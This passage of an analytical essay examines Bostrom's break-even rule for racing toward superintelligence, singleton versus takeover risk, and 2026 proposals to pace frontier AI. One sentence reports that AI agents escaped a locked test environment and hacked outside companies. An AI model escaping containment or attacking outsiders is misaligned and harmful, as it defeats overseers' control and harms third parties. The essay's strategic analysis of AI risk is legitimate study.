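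Bostrom doesn't present *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a complete answer. In his preface to the forum version, he writes that he put off the analysis of existential risk for later work that may never appear. In the comments on the paper, someone who seems to be Bostrom writes that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless interprets the paper as mostly a case for rushing, and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

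### Reasons to distrust the calculation

All the inputs to the break-even rule are guesses, and small changes in them can reverse its result. With *b* at 10%, lowering *l* from 60% to 30% brings the limit for the fast route down to 9%, below the risk on the careful route. Keeping *l* at 60% and raising *f* from 30% to 50% takes the limit up to 30%. Nobody knows these quantities well enough to say whether the rule justifies no extra risk or twenty percentage points of it. A project that stands to gain from going fast can easily find estimates that justify doing so.

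The mistakes also differ in whether people can recover from them. If a takeoff kills everyone, nobody can try again, whereas powers that fall into an arms race might still negotiate their way out. One can include this in the rule by lowering *l* for failures that people could repair. Some failures, such as the loss of consciousness through competition, might be as final as extinction. Still, people on the careful route will learn more about *f*, *l* and *b* as time passes and may be able to change course, while those on the fast route give up that option early.

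The people exposed to the risk haven't agreed to it either. If a failed takeoff would kill everyone, eight extra percentage points of risk amount to 640 million expected deaths among eight billion people. Bostrom's 2026 paper compares superintelligence to dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. But a patient decides about their own operation, while a few companies or governments would be deciding this for everyone. People's interests also differ, since, as Bostrom points out, the old and the seriously ill have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy.

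Finally, the rule describes one decision-maker choosing between two routes, but several projects could use it. If two projects both accept a takeoff risk of 18% to get ahead and neither gains a lead, the world takes the higher risk and ends up divided anyway. Its score is then 0.82 × 0.82, or 0.67, compared with 0.74 if both had been careful. Each project is also likely to trust itself to rule more than outsiders do. If a project puts *b* at 10% and a neutral observer puts it at 25%, the project would accept a takeoff risk of up to 18%, but the observer would accept less than 2%.

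### Cooperating before the takeoff

Early cooperation might both lower the takeoff risk and make a singleton more likely, which would remove the need to trade one against the other. In the race model, when µ is 2, enmity is complete and nobody's ability is known, merging five teams into two lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to zero. Bostrom adds that partners can share ideas about controlling AI, which rivals tend to keep to themselves. He thinks most of the expected harm from competition comes from reduced precautions, which can happen even if nobody fights.

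Suppose a joint project had a 7% takeoff risk and a 60% chance of becoming a singleton, with the other figures as before. It would score 0.93 × 0.868, or about 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the careful route and about 0.77 for a fast route with a 15% takeoff risk. The joint project would score highest even though it is less likely than the fast route to produce a singleton.

Cooperation could also prevent a singleton where a fast takeoff would otherwise have put one project in control. Projects might cooperate just enough to keep pace with one another, or countries might build one system together but refuse to let it govern. Bostrom suggests that they would probably choose to remain divided only if they foresaw no catastrophe from it. That seems too generous to them. The governments that founded the United Nations in 1945 kept the world divided, with vetoes for the strongest states, because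 they wanted to stay independent, even though they had no assurance that this would be safe.

A joint project would also be hard to run. Bostrom thinks its scientists might have to be physically isolated from the rest of the world, with a single monitored communication channel. Brundage replies that such secrecy makes less sense if building AI is a long, gradual job. A software developer who read *Superintelligence 28* doubted that a big international team could write good software, and suggested that one small team write it while outside teams learned the system and looked for flaws.

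Bostrom also worries that working together too early could speed up AI, so he proposed starting with a norm, the "common good principle", that superintelligence should serve all of humanity and widely shared ethical ideals. Companies could adopt it cheaply through a windfall clause, promising to share any yearly profits above, say, a trillion dollars with everyone. Countries could promise something similar if their economies came to dominate world output. Such promises would reduce enmity, because losing the race would no longer mean losing everything. One reader thought everybody would support the principle until they gained an advantage. This is the commitment problem again, so the promises would need some means of enforcement before anyone had won.

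### Pacing the frontier

In 2026 cooperation on the speed of AI development became a practical question. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic asked for a globally coordinated slowdown or temporary pause. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman then said the industry might have to pace development. The two arming powers in the first section also face a prisoner's dilemma.

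Later that month, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of the leading companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare a way to slow down but didn't yet ask for a slowdown. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately.

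Amodei published his own plan that month. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that "even an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, much like the outside teams the software developer had suggested. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and governments would try to bring in the rest of the world.

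If Amodei is right about the extra time, delay competes directly with the sixth premise. In the break-even example, a delay that lowered takeoff risk from 18% to 10% would be worth exactly as much as replacing a divided world with a singleton. The delay also seems easier to arrange.

The two most powerful governments didn't welcome the call. The newsletter writer Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed the call as a Cold War tactic. Trump's remark expresses the belief that produces high enmity in the race model.

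On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic also stopped using each new frontier model to develop its successors during the model's first 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei asked for a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

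Bostrom's 2026 paper calls this kind of voluntary delay burning a lead, and describes it as one of the more attractive ways to pause. It needs no new authority, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But a lead of a few months is too short for a pause of several years. If a leader waited 90 days before using each new model for research, a rival three months behind that didn't wait would catch up after one round. If everyone waited, the order would stay the same, but each advantage would take longer to lead to the next. Both outcomes make a decisive strategic advantage less likely, so supporters of pacing are in effect giving up some chance of a singleton for a safer takeoff.

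OpenAI's leaders responded within hours. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. If everyone kept to such a limit, no project could get far ahead in intelligence, though it could still own more computers. Inspectors would have to check every large computing centre in the world, which raises the same problems as the treaties discussed earlier.

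Amodei opposes a full pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The break-even rule can include this worry. Suppose the careful route carries a 20% chance that a hostile rival forms a singleton first, and that such a singleton has a 60% chance of being worthless. With *b* at 10%, the risk limit for the fast route rises from 18% to about 26%. A Chinese official could do the same calculation with the countries reversed and reach the same conclusion. Each side would then take risks that it would reject if it could trust the other to wait.

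Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The company tries to show by example that responsible development is possible, but it also races towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race. He argues that it could set the same example from second place.

Other critics disagree about whether the government should have more or less power. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. By contrast, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never addresses how to align the officials who could switch it off.

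Bostrom's 2026 paper lists many ways that a pause could backfire. If it exempted national security, the work might move into military programmes. If it stopped new models while chips and algorithms kept improving, the resulting overhang could make the eventual takeoff faster and more dangerous. A worldwide ban with strict enforcement might never end, or might grow into a totalitarian system, which would be a bad singleton formed before superintelligence existed.

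He thinks a more limited agreement might be possible if American and Chinese projects were nearly level as they came close to building dangerous systems. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that the biggest computing centres were idle. They could do this without agreeing on who should govern the world afterwards.
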